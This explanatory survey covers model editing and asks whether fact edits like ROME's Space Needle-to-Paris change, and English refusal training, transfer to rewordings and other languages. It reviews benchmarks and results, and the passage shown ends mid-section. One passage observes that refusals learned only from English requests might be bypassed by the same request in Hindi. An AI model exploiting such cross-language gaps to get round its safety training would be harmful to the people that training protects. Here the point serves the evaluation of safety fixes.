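# Whether knowledge edits and behavioural fixes in language models transfer across paraphrases and languages

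## What a correction is, and what it means for it to transfer

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. What it learns about the world is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, and some of it is wrong from the start or goes out of date. Retraining the model each time a country changes its prime minister would cost too much, so developers patch the trained model instead. They usually write the patch in one phrasing and one language, most often English. The patch may or may not work when users ask in other words or other languages.

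A correction can be a knowledge edit or a behavioural fix. A knowledge edit replaces one stored fact with another. In the running example here, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited a model so that it placed the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris. The new claim is deliberately false, so the model is very unlikely to have read it during training. If the model answers "Paris" after the edit, the edit is almost certainly the cause.

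A behavioural fix changes how a model acts across a class of inputs. The running example is refusal training in English, in which developers pair requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for building a bomb, with refusals and train the model on these pairs until it declines. Unlike an edit to a fact, which has one right answer, a refusal can be worded in many acceptable ways, and nobody can list every request the training should cover.

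### The edited fact and how researchers score it

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, here (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). An edit changes only the object. In the notation of Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, it is (s, r, o → o\*), with o\* = Paris. Models take text and not triples, so someone has to turn s and r into a prompt, and a great many prompts express the same pair. Call the set of them X. The ideal edited model f\* then relates to the original model f as follows:

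- f\*(x) = o\* for every prompt x in X
- f\*(x) = f(x) for every prompt x outside X

Nobody can test every prompt on either side of that line, so evaluations use a sample. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) described three properties to measure, and most later work has kept them. Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the exact prompt used for the edit. Generality is how often it does so when the prompt is reworded in the same language, such as "Who is the UK PM?" for "Who is the prime minister of the UK?". Locality is how far answers to unrelated questions stay the same. A fourth property, cross-lingual transfer, is how far an edit in a source language takes effect in a target language. For the Space Needle, the tests look like this:

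| Prompt after an English edit | Answer wanted | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle is in the city of … | Paris | Reliability |
| Which city should I fly to if I want to see the Space Needle? | Paris | Generality |
| In welcher Stadt steht die Space Needle? | Paris | Transfer to German |
| स्पेस नीडल किस शहर में है? | पेरिस | Transfer to Hindi |
| Pike Place Market is in the city of … | Seattle | Locality |

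The tower's name and the answer are spelled the same in German as in English, but in Hindi they share no letters with the English. This makes the German test much easier to pass for the wrong reasons.

Generality can in principle include translation, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues list language among the ways in which equivalent prompts can differ. But most evaluations reword prompts only within the language of the edit, so a high generality score usually leaves other languages untested. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) therefore state the cross-lingual requirement separately in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. If T is translation into the target language, the edited model has to return T(o\*) for every prompt in T(X) and leave its answers to all other target-language prompts unchanged. An English edit can thus fail in Hindi by having no effect or by damaging Hindi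 answers that have nothing to do with towers. The same team also scored portability, which requires a further step of reasoning from the edited fact (which country is the Space Needle in?).

The names of the scores are fairly standard, but papers calculate them differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. Mitchell and colleagues counted an edit as successful when the new answer was the model's top prediction. Meng and colleagues used a looser rule on CounterFact, their dataset of false facts, where an edit succeeds if the model assigns "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle", even if it would write a third word. They called the score on the edit prompt efficacy. Wang, Liang and colleagues compared the generated answer with the correct one by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping tokens. Locality tests also differ. Mitchell and colleagues drew the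 unrelated question at random, whereas CounterFact uses questions about neighbours, which are other subjects for which the old object is true. Pike Place Market is one such neighbour, and a question about it is a harder test than one about football.

Any of these scores can be above zero before an edit. An unedited model may happen to rank "Paris" above "Seattle" for some prompts, and partial credit can reward a wrong answer that shares a token with the right one. The unedited floor is the score before any edit, and only the amount above it counts as transfer.

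### The families of editors

The oldest way to edit a model is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the corrected example, sometimes with a limit on how much the weights can change. But according to Mitchell and colleagues, training on a single example tends to overfit.

Hypernetwork editors use a second, smaller network to work out the weight change. MEND, built by Mitchell and colleagues, starts from the gradient, the direction in which fine-tuning would push the weights, and the small network turns it into a more targeted change. The small network learns from many practice edits, on which it has to get a rephrased question right while leaving an unrelated answer unchanged. *PropMEND* (2025), which builds on MEND, identifies a major limitation in how those practice objectives are structured. If every practice rephrasing is in English, the training doesn't reward edits for working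 in Hindi.

Locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, look for the layers that matter for a fact and use the model's internal vectors to compute a change to the weights there.

The last family leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores the new fact outside them. SERAC stores edits in a cache and uses a classifier to decide whether any of them applies to an incoming question. IKE, an in-context editor, puts the new fact into the prompt along with some demonstrations. ReMaKE, from *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing* (2023), does this across languages. Its retriever maps questions and stored facts into a shared multilingual space, so a Hindi question can retrieve a fact stored in English. *Editing Across Languages* (Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi, 2025) divides multilingual editors in much the same way, into parameter-based, memory-based, fine-tuning and hypernetwork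 approaches.

### The key-value picture and the ROME update

Locate-then-edit methods calculate their weight change with an explicit formula, so we can analyse how that change affects the way the model handles a translated question.

In a transformer, the network design behind these models, each token has a vector that every layer updates in two stages. First, attention carries information from one token to another. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the token's vector.

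Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the MLP as a lookup that computes f(x·Kᵀ)·V. Each row of K is a key, a pattern to match against the input, and the strength of the match sets how much of the corresponding row of V, the value, goes into the output. They asked people to inspect the texts that activated individual keys and label each pattern as shallow (a recurring string of words) or semantic (a recurring topic). One key matched texts ending in the word "substitutes", and another matched texts about television shows. The model was trained on English text, so "semantic" here means independent of wording within English. The results leave open whether the television key would also match a German text about television.

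ROME also treats the layer as a key-value memory but defines the key differently. Its key is the whole vector of match strengths passed from the first matrix to the second, which is an activation rather than a row of weights. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses "key" for activations. The second matrix, W, turns a key k into a value v = Wk. If k represents the Space Needle, v contains the information the layer supplies about it, including its city.

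Meng and colleagues used a procedure called causal tracing to choose where to edit. They ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's tokens to make the right answer less likely. They then restored internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. This led them to MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. An edit need not be made in the layer where the fact is stored. The edit then takes three steps.

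1. Find the key k₁. The editor feeds in the subject after about 50 short random openings and averages the key that the layer produces at the last token of "Space Needle".
2. Find the value v₁. The editor searches for a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the tower remains a tower.
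3. Write the pair into W.

The layer currently answers k₁ with Wk₁, and the edit wants v₁. The difference is the residual:

r₁ = v₁ − Wk₁

ROME writes this residual at k₁ by replacing W with

W′ = W + r₁uᵀ, where uᵀ = k₁ᵀC⁻¹ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

Here C = KKᵀ, where K now stands for a large collection of ordinary keys. The editor estimates C from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives Rank-One Model Editing its name. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes the update in the same form.

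The formula comes from minimising the squared error on the old key-value pairs, subject to W′k₁ = v₁. If K and V hold the old keys and values, the original matrix satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk₁ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λk₁ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ, and the constraint then fixes Λ at r₁/(k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

Since uᵀk₁ = 1, the new matrix returns Wk₁ + r₁ = v₁ at the edited key, as intended. For any other key k, it returns Wk + (uᵀk)r₁, so every other question receives the same residual r₁, scaled by uᵀk, which depends on how closely its key matches k₁. If the Hindi name of the tower produces a key for which uᵀk is near zero, this layer behaves on the Hindi question as though no edit had taken place. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026)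 emphasises that the editor computes the whole update from source-language representations, so the update uses no information about Hindi.

MEMIT extends the same calculation to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. To protect existing facts, AlphaEdit adds a projection that confines the change to directions their keys do not use.

### Changing behaviour instead of a fact

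Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train behavioural fixes, which have no triple and no single key to write at. DPO takes pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. In refusal training, the preferred reply to the bomb request is the refusal.

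Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, so that the model could not provide it even if it did not refuse the request. Wang, Zhu and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for removing the influence of individual training samples.

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal state while it runs, without changing the weights. Researchers often compute the vector by taking the model's average state on one set of prompts, such as harmful requests, and subtracting its average state on a contrasting set, such as harmless ones.

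The same scores apply to behavioural fixes, with some adjustment. One can give the model a harmful request as it was worded in training, then reworded, then in German and in Hindi, and count refusals each time. The equivalent of locality is that the model still answers harmless questions, including those about chemistry or explosives. The refusal rate before the English training matters here as well, because the model may already have refused some Hindi requests.

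### Two hypotheses about what a correction attaches to

Under the hypothesis of language-independent representations, a model turns a question into the same internal state whatever its wording or language. Verma and colleagues use the older word "interlingua" for such a shared space. If the hypothesis is right, a correction that attaches to the shared state should take effect wherever that state occurs. The model should then score about as well on the reworded English question as on the original, and also on the German and Hindi questions, apart from losses due to its weaker command of Hindi. English refusal training should likewise cover a Hindi request, provided the model understands enough of it to recognise what the user is asking for.

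The rival hypothesis is that representations are surface-bound, meaning that the state depends on particular words, a script or a language. The edit should then work on the exact prompt, weaken as the wording moves away from it, and weaken further under translation. It should also transfer better to languages that share strings with the original prompt, so German, which keeps "Space Needle", should do better than Hindi, which does not. A refusal learned from English requests would be a response to English phrasings of harm, and a Hindi request could get past it even when the model understands the request.

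On their project page, Meng and colleagues draw a related contrast between knowing a fact and merely saying it, and they treat robustness to rewording as one mark of knowing. But rewording alone can't decide between the two hypotheses, because a state might be the same for every English phrasing and still be specific to English. Translation into a language with another script is a better test.

A model might also share some representations across languages and keep others separate. English and German might share a state that Hindi does not. The model might represent a fact's subject in a common form but its answer in a language-specific one, which in ROME's terms would mean shared keys and separate values. It might share facts across languages but not rules of conduct, or the reverse.

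Test scores are also only indirect evidence of how a model stores facts across languages. An edit may fail to transfer because the editor changed poorly chosen weights, even if the model doesn't store the fact separately for each language. When ReMaKE answers a Hindi question from an English fact, its retriever matches the question to the fact outside the model's weights, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model stores its own facts in a shared form.

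## Rewording tests: does an edited fact survive a change of phrasing?

In an early paper on editing facts, *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) found that a model fine-tuned on one phrasing of a corrected fact gives the new answer to the training question but often not to its paraphrases. They instead trained a hypernetwork to predict the weight change. Its edits tended to carry over to paraphrases, and did so more often when its training included automatically generated paraphrases. MEND's practice edits also use generated paraphrases.

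ROME and MEMIT have no such training. They vary the words in front of the prompt while computing the edit, but they state the fact in only one phrasing. If their edits work on paraphrases, it must be largely because of how the model already processes those paraphrases. These two editors are therefore more informative about what an edit attaches to.

### High scores on paraphrases

ROME and MEMIT easily pass the usual paraphrase test. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, tested them on EVOKE, a benchmark of false facts that draws on CounterFact and two related datasets. One edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The edit prompt is "Spike Hughes originates from", and the paraphrase is "Spike Hughes is native to". On Llama-3.1-8B, ROME scored 99.2% on paraphrases, MEMIT 99.4% and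 MEND 77.6%. The unedited model scored 8.5%, so nearly all of the paraphrase success comes from the edits.

However, EVOKE follows CounterFact's looser scoring rule, so "Philadelphia" only has to outrank "London". Plain fine-tuning also did very well by this rule, scoring 98.7%, 21 points above MEND. But the fine-tuned model preferred "Philadelphia" to the right answer on 88.2% of other questions about the same subject, and on 92.2% of questions about the same relation for someone else. It had mostly learned to favour the new answer everywhere. Paraphrase scores can't be used to distinguish that from a real change of fact, because "Philadelphia" is the right answer to every paraphrase.

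The floor is also much higher on some datasets than on EVOKE. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Llama2-7B on three common editing datasets before any edit and found accuracies of 37%, 47% and 61%. After a ROME edit, the scores were between 96% and 97%, but the model already had a good part of that accuracy before the edit.

### Letting the model write its own answer

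Many evaluations use teacher forcing, a procedure borrowed from training in which the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer while testing it. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, examined how much this inflates the results. One of their edits teaches a model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola, and the reworded question is "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?". If each name counts as one token, the test goes like this:

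1. The evaluator gives the model the question and records the most probable next token. Suppose it is "Walter".
2. The evaluator marks "Walter" wrong, but puts "Horacio" into the text anyway.
3. The model now continues from "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? Horacio". It may well produce "Coppola", since the first name gives the surname away.
4. The evaluator stops after two tokens, because the correct answer has two, and awards half marks.

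A user would never supply "Horacio". In free generation (autoregressive decoding), the model continues from its own "Walter", with no stopping point set in advance.

Yang and colleagues compared the usual procedure with one closer to ordinary question answering. They put a short instruction before the question, let the model write freely until it produced a stopping token, and had another language model judge the answer. They did this for six editors and three models, making one edit at a time. The datasets were CounterFact, ZsRE (a question-answering set that editing papers often use) and their own QAEdit, from which they kept only questions that the unedited model had got wrong. Their averages, in per cent, were:

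| Dataset | Edit question, usual test | Edit question, free answer | Reworded question, usual test | Reworded question, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

On ZsRE and QAEdit, most of the fall in the last column has little to do with rewording, since the edited models did almost as badly on the question used for the edit. When they had to write their own answers, rewording lowered their scores by only about four more points. On CounterFact, however, rewording halved the score.

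The CounterFact row also shows how much results depend on the scoring rule. Under the usual test, ROME edits to Llama-3-8B scored 42.2% on reworded CounterFact prompts, far below the 99.2% on EVOKE, which uses much of the same material. The model versions and test items differ somewhat, but the most likely explanation for the bulk of the gap is that Yang and colleagues required the model to predict the new answer, not just rank it above the old one.

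Teacher forcing is a smaller part of the problem than its reputation suggests. In controlled tests of the exact edit question on Llama-3-8B, removing teacher forcing alone lowered ROME's score from 98.5% to 96.7%, or from 93.0% to 85.1% with an instruction before the question. Letting the model decide when to stop had a larger effect. With free generation and a judge in both conditions, it lowered ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8%, or from 78.3% to 55.6% with the instruction. The models often wrote the right answer and kept going. One gave "April 1st" and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times, which counts as incorrect under the judge's instructions. A contradiction is a real failure, but repetition still gives the reader the right answer.

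GRACE is an editor that stores corrections outside the weights and applies one when the model's internal state is close enough to a stored state. In these tests, under teacher forcing, it scored 99.8% on the bare edit question but 41.2% when the instruction was placed before the same question. The correction clearly depended on surface form, but because that dependence was in GRACE's lookup, the result is little evidence about how the underlying model holds facts.

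GRACE's results also show why paraphrase scores should be compared with the unedited model's score. On QAEdit, Llama-2-7b-chat edited with GRACE and answering freely was right on 1.2% of the edit questions and 8.7% of the reworded ones. Rewording is unlikely to have made the edit work better, so the unedited model probably knew some of these answers already and missed them only in the original phrasing.

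### The same prompt after a distracting sentence

People usually ask about a fact in the middle of a text or conversation. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) kept the edit prompt unchanged and varied the text before it. Their dataset, CHED, covers 21,782 facts from CounterFact. For each fact, they used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to find entities connected to the subject, the old object or the new object. A language model then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each chosen entity. For example, if an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, a sentence about FIBA, the international basketball federation, precedes the prompt.

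They counted an edit as successful only if the model wrote the new object within 50 tokens and never wrote the old one. MEMIT, after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, gave these results:

| Text before the prompt | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9 |
| Sentence with the new object ("soccer") | 93.6 |
| Sentence with an entity related to the new object | 88.0 |
| Sentence with an entity related to the subject | 82.2 |
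| Sentence with an entity related to the old object ("FIBA") | 72.7 |
| Sentence with the old object ("basketball") | 46.4 |

The figure of 46.4% is a little too strict, since a model that has just read about basketball may mention it again without answering the question wrongly. The 72.7% is harder to dismiss. Extra text in front is not enough to cause the drop. In a shorter test, which gave the model ten tokens to answer, MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time after a sentence related to the old object and 92.4% after a random sentence. When the sentence came in a user's chat message, the gap widened, with success rates of 73.9% and 87.4%. Success also depended on how distinctive the related word was. It was 88.0%, close to the figure with no context, for words that appear with many different facts, and 72.7% for rare and characteristic ones. The name alone, without a sentence around it, had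 about the same effect.

The old fact seems to come back. Park and colleagues traced one example through the layers of a model edited to associate Tim Cook with Amazon. After a question about the iPhone, "Apple" gradually emerged in the later layers. ROME and MEMIT make the new object more likely but do not remove every way the model can retrieve the old one. A word such as "iPhone" may strengthen one of the remaining ways.

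Text before the subject is another possible cause, and it can act together with the first. It changes the vector that the model computes for the subject, so the key may move away from the one at which the editor wrote. Park and colleagues built an editor, CoRE, that computes its edits after more varied contexts and penalises differences between the resulting internal states. CoRE raised success from 72.7% to 83.1% when sentences related to the old object came before the prompt, and from 73.2% to 79.7% on paraphrases. These gains suggest that unstable internal states caused part of the loss. The remaining failures do not necessarily mean that the model failed to recognise the question.

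### Other forms of question

A paraphrase usually keeps the direction and format of the original question. Huang and colleagues tried formats that change more. They built HalluEditBench from facts that each of three models demonstrably got wrong, such as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, and corrected them with seven editing techniques. For this fact, the right answer is El Cerro del Aripo, and Llama3-8B had invented a "Pierrepont Hill". After the correction, they asked:

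- a rephrased question (what is the name of the highest peak?)
- a yes/no question with the right answer in it, and another with the invented one
- a multiple-choice question with four options
- a reversed question (which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point?)

Every technique except in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt, improved the scores on these questions only slightly or made them worse. GRACE, which was almost always the best on the original question, scored below the unedited model on every format.

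Low scores on these formats count against the editing methods, but the evidence is mixed. The unedited models sometimes answered the new formats correctly even though they had failed the original question, so the baseline was above zero. This is partly due to guessing, which has a one-in-two chance of success on yes/no questions and one in four on multiple choice. A model that tends to answer "yes" will pass one of the two yes/no questions and fail the other without using the edit. Reversed questions also require more than recognising a paraphrase. Models that learn a fact in one direction during ordinary training often can't produce it in the other (the "reversal curse"), so an edit that fails on reversed questions may be behaving like any other fact in the model.

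In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested a gentler change of format on CounterFact, turning the prompt into a sentence with a blank to fill in. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, ROME scored 99.9% on the edit prompt, 74.7% on ordinary paraphrases and 66.7% on the blanks. MEMIT scored 99.9%, 78.2% and 73.4%. SERAC fell from 97.9% on paraphrases to 1.4% on blanks, while IKE, which puts the fact in the prompt, still scored 97.8% on blanks. Since the model could understand the blanks when given the fact, SERAC's drop probably came from the classifier that decides whether a stored edit applies. The losses for ROME and MEMIT are moderate, but they are more interesting because these methods change the model itself.

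### Conversations in which the old fact returns

In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 play the user in conversations with Llama-2-7B-chat about 50 facts that MEMIT had successfully edited in the model. GPT-4 approached each fact through related topics without revealing the new answer, and human annotators read the transcripts. In 38% of the conversations, the edited model first gave the new answer and later went back to the original one. In another 22%, it withdrew the new answer without returning to the original. One edit had changed the author of *Misery* from Stephen King to the biologist Richard Dawkins. The model named Dawkins as the author until the conversation turned to his profession, and then it contradicted itself.

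An edited falsehood conflicts with all the model's other information about Dawkins and King, so some of this pressure would not arise when an edit corrects a real error. More importantly, chat models also abandon true answers when users push back. In the same study, when the prompt cast doubt on the answer, ROME fell to 16.9% and MEMIT to 24.2%. IKE, which leaves the weights unchanged, fell furthest, from 99.7% to 1.3%. This suggests that the test largely measures how readily the model changes its answer when challenged, whatever the form of the correction.

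Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern. They told edited models that their answers were wrong and asked them to confirm the corrected fact with "yes" or "no", for up to ten rounds. On Llama2-7B, every editing method's scores fell sharply. On Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, scores for ROME and MEMIT barely changed. Answering "yes" is easier than defending a claim in open conversation, so this does not refute the 38% figure. But Ma and colleagues measured that figure on a Llama-2 chat model, and it may not apply to other models.

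### Edits that attach to the subject's name

All the paraphrases so far keep the subject's name unchanged. "Spike Hughes originates from" becomes "Spike Hughes is native to", and "To whom was Grete Stern married?" becomes "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?". This leaves open whether the model has learned a new fact about the person or only associates the name with the new answer.

Ye and colleagues tested this by keeping the subject and changing the relation. After the edit about Spike Hughes's origin, the model has to complete "The profession of Spike Hughes is", where "Philadelphia" is plainly wrong. They compared this with prompts that keep the relation but change the subject, such as "Max Mosley originates from". The figures show how often the model gave the new object a higher probability than the correct answer, in per cent:

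| Model | Same subject, other relation: before edit | After MEMIT | Other subject, same relation: before edit | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 72.9 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4 | 70.3 | 16.2 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3 | 75.3 | 13.8 | 18.6 |

The edit raised the score only about five to eight points above the unedited baseline for a different subject, but about 70 points for a different relation of the same subject. ROME showed the same tendency, which researchers call subject overfitting, with scores between 51% and 67% on these three models.

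The ROME formula suggests why this happens. The editor writes at the last token of the subject, and a model of this kind processes text from left to right, so its vector there depends only on that token and the ones before it. "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle opened in the year" are identical up to "Needle", so they produce the same key there and receive the same residual, which the editor chose to make "Paris" likely. The layers above must then rule out a city as the answer to the second prompt. Questions that mention the relation before the name can produce a somewhat different key, but the editor averages over random openings, which makes the edit less sensitive to that difference.

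Two quite different rules would thus give the same score on standard paraphrases:

| Prompt | If the model has moved the tower to Paris | If the name "Space Needle" triggers "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle is in the city of … | Paris | Paris |
| Which city should I fly to if I want to see the Space Needle? | Paris | Paris |
| In which year did the Space Needle open? | 1962 | Paris |
| Which city has the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair? | Paris | Seattle |

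Adding more paraphrases that keep the name cannot distinguish the two columns. EVOKE includes questions like the third, which detect an edit that applies too widely. Questions like the fourth are rarer, and they detect an edit that fails when the name is missing.

Ma and colleagues came close to a test of the fourth kind. They placed a passage about the subject before the prompt and replaced the subject's name in the prompt with a pronoun. This lowered ROME's score from 55.7%, with the passage and the full name, to 21.3%, and MEMIT's from 81.2% to 39.6%. IKE's score fell much less, from 93.2% to 83.5%, so most of the loss for ROME and MEMIT probably didn't come from the model failing to work out whom the pronoun meant. Their edits depended on having the name in the prompt itself, even though it still appeared in the passage, where the edited layer could have acted on it.

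This is the best evidence from the rewording tests that the correction is tied to particular wording, but the model's own knowledge may not be. An edit written at the subject's last token would tend to depend on the subject's name even if the model stores its other facts by meaning.

### Why one edited sentence cannot settle the rest

Ye and colleagues argue that editing faces a more basic obstacle, which they call non-identifiability. An edit specifies a sentence, and many different models can fit that sentence perfectly while differing in everything else. Nothing in the editing objective selects the model people want.

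The argument follows from how a language model assigns probability to text. Let p be the target distribution that the edit describes, and P the distribution of the edited model. The editor tries to make the mismatch between them zero, measured by

KL[p ‖ P] = Σₓ p(x) log (p(x) / P(x))

Suppose p puts all its weight on one sentence made of the tokens x₁ … xₙ. The mismatch then reduces to

−log P(x₁ … xₙ) = −Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

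This sum includes only the model's predictions after each opening stretch of the edited sentence, from "The" and "The Space" up to "The Space Needle is in the city of". It does not include what the model predicts after "Which city should I fly to". Two models that make the same predictions on the edited sentence therefore fit the edit equally well, even if one answers "Paris" to that question and the other answers "Seattle". The model's answer to the question must come from what Ye and colleagues call inductive biases, meaning the state of the model before the edit and how the editor changes it.

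When MEMIT searches for the vector that will produce the new answer, it uses a learning rate of 0.5, a setting that most locate-then-edit methods had inherited without comment. This rate produces large steps, and although MEMIT scales back vectors that grow too long, the results still lie well outside the model's normal range. Ye and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.01 and allowed more steps. The edit still succeeded, and Llama-3.1-8B overfitted less than it did with MEMIT-LTI, a version of MEMIT that adds three constraints to reduce overfitting. Because both settings satisfied the same objective but produced different behaviour on other prompts, at least some of the subject overfitting in the table above comes from the editor's settings.

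The non-identifiability argument is mathematically sound, but it shows only that success on other prompts isn't guaranteed, not that it is unlikely. Ye and colleagues apply it to questions that combine the edited fact with another one. It applies equally to simple paraphrases, on which ROME and MEMIT score over 99% by the lenient rule. It also applies to ordinary training, since no collection of text covers every question that a model will later answer well.

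The edited sentence does not determine the answer to a paraphrase, so a correct answer on a rewording test must depend on the model and the editing method. ROME does not learn from paraphrases, so when its edits survive rewording, a plausible explanation is that the model already had similar internal states for the two phrasings. De Cao, Aziz and Titov instead add paraphrases to training. This specifies the answers to some reworded questions, but makes the test less informative about how the model represented those questions beforehand.

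### Two-step questions in a chat window

Ye and colleagues argue that editing can't guarantee generality, but they report that it often appears anyway. Earlier tests of two-step questions usually gave the model an unfinished sentence and checked the probability of the final answer. Ye and colleagues instead put the questions to edited models as ordinary chat messages, with no instruction to reason step by step. After the Spike Hughes edit, for example, one question asks which famous food people associate with the city he comes from, and the right answer is now cheesesteaks.

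A second language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for factuality, meaning whether it reasoned correctly from the new fact. After ROME edits, Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8, up from 6.4 before editing, while Mistral-7B scored 64.6 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.0. When people scored 100 of the outputs by the same rubric, their scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the model's. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Huang and colleagues, who found that most editors lowered accuracy on questions of two to six steps. One difference is that Huang and colleagues inserted true facts, and their unedited models already answered some of the longer questions correctly. Their accuracy therefore had room to fall, while the models in the EVOKE test started close to zero.

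Most of the scores behind the average of 65.8 were at one extreme or the other. On Qwen3.5-9B with ROME, 56.7% of replies received full marks and 24.2% received none. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that the model either retrieves the edited fact and completes the whole chain, or doesn't use the fact at all. That is plausible, but the rubric contributes to the pattern because any reply that falls back on the old fact gets zero. In one such reply, a model edited with MEMIT stated the new fact and then retracted it, much as in Ma and colleagues' conversations.

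They also suggest that more capable models combine edited facts better. Scores for ROME and MEMIT rise across their four models, from Qwen1.5-0.5B to Qwen3.5-9B. But scores for MEND and fine-tuning don't rise steadily, and four models from different families are a small sample.

For someone using the model, who needs only the right answer, this largely restores the case that edits generalise. Many earlier tests gave models no chance to reach that answer in the way they normally would. The result is much weaker evidence of what the edit changed inside the model. Among the correct replies from the edited Qwen3.5-9B, 81.3% wrote out the steps, first stating something like "Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia" and then naming a food from Philadelphia. The first step restates the question in nearly the same words as the edit, and the second uses knowledge that the edit never touched. An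 edit tied only to surface wording would pass in the same way, provided the model could get from the user's question to the edited phrasing.

The unedited model also reasoned in steps on 75% of the questions it answered correctly, so editing did not create the habit. The edited model gave some correct answers directly, and these might show a change that reaches beyond the edited phrasing. But the scores do not distinguish them from answers it reached by working through the steps without writing them down.

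Some of the successful replies also suggest that the edit's effect still depends largely on the subject's name. One MEMIT edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play, to Tamil. When asked where that language has official status, Qwen3.5-9B correctly listed places in India and Sri Lanka, but also described the play as a Tamil epic poem. Another edit moved a German railway station to Switzerland, and the model supplied a Swiss canton for it. A person who accepted the new fact might invent such details too, but they would also be expected if the edit had pushed everything about the subject towards the new object.

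The chat experiment therefore leaves the fourth question about the Space Needle unanswered. All of its example questions name the edited subject, so the model never has to identify the subject from a description. A harder test would be to ask about the food of the city where a certain musician was born, identifying him only by his work. Translation poses a similar difficulty even in a one-step question, because it can change the subject's name as well as the rest of the sentence.

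## Multilingual benchmarks: does an edited fact reach other languages?

Multilingual benchmarks test edits on translated questions, using the same fact written out in two or more languages. In a sample item, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, replace the true claim that the main economic form in medieval Europe was the manorial economy with the false claim that it was industrial manufacturing. A test from English to Chinese has four steps:

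1. The researchers edit the model with the English sentence only.
2. They give it the Chinese opening 中世纪欧洲的主要经济形式是 ("The main economic form in medieval Europe was") and compare its prediction with 工业制造 ("industrial manufacturing").
3. They reword the sentence in both languages to measure generality.
4. They ask unrelated questions in both languages to measure locality.

They then take a fresh copy of the model and swap the languages. To pass the second step, the model has to connect the Chinese name for medieval Europe with an English edit and give the new answer in Chinese, although the edit contained no Chinese.

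### The early benchmarks

Work from before 2025 is now mainly of historical interest, but it set the pattern for later tests. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022) defined the task in *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing* and tested it on mLAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts in 53 languages. They edited in one language at a time and checked sentences from all 53. Editors developed for a single language, such as MEND, failed to carry edits over to other languages. The scores are averages over all languages, so they don't show which languages an edit reached. The desired answer could also be one the model already gave, which would count as a success even without an edit.

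Wang and colleagues noted that this work used mBERT, an older model for understanding text, and moved the test to models that generate it. They had GPT-4 translate 1,037 test questions from ZsRE into Chinese, and three translators checked the results and corrected about 6% of them. The benchmark, Bi-ZsRE, includes a reworded version of each question in both languages. The best of their four models was Baichuan2-7B, which supports English and Chinese. After English edits, it scored as follows on the reworded questions (in per cent):

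| Editor | English, F1 | English, exact match | Chinese, F1 | Chinese, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KN | 9.7 | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 73.2 | 59.9 | 29.8 | 7.5 |
| MEMIT | 82.5 | 73.2 | 32.1 | 11.1 |
| IKE | 77.7 | 70.3 | 97.0 | 95.9 |

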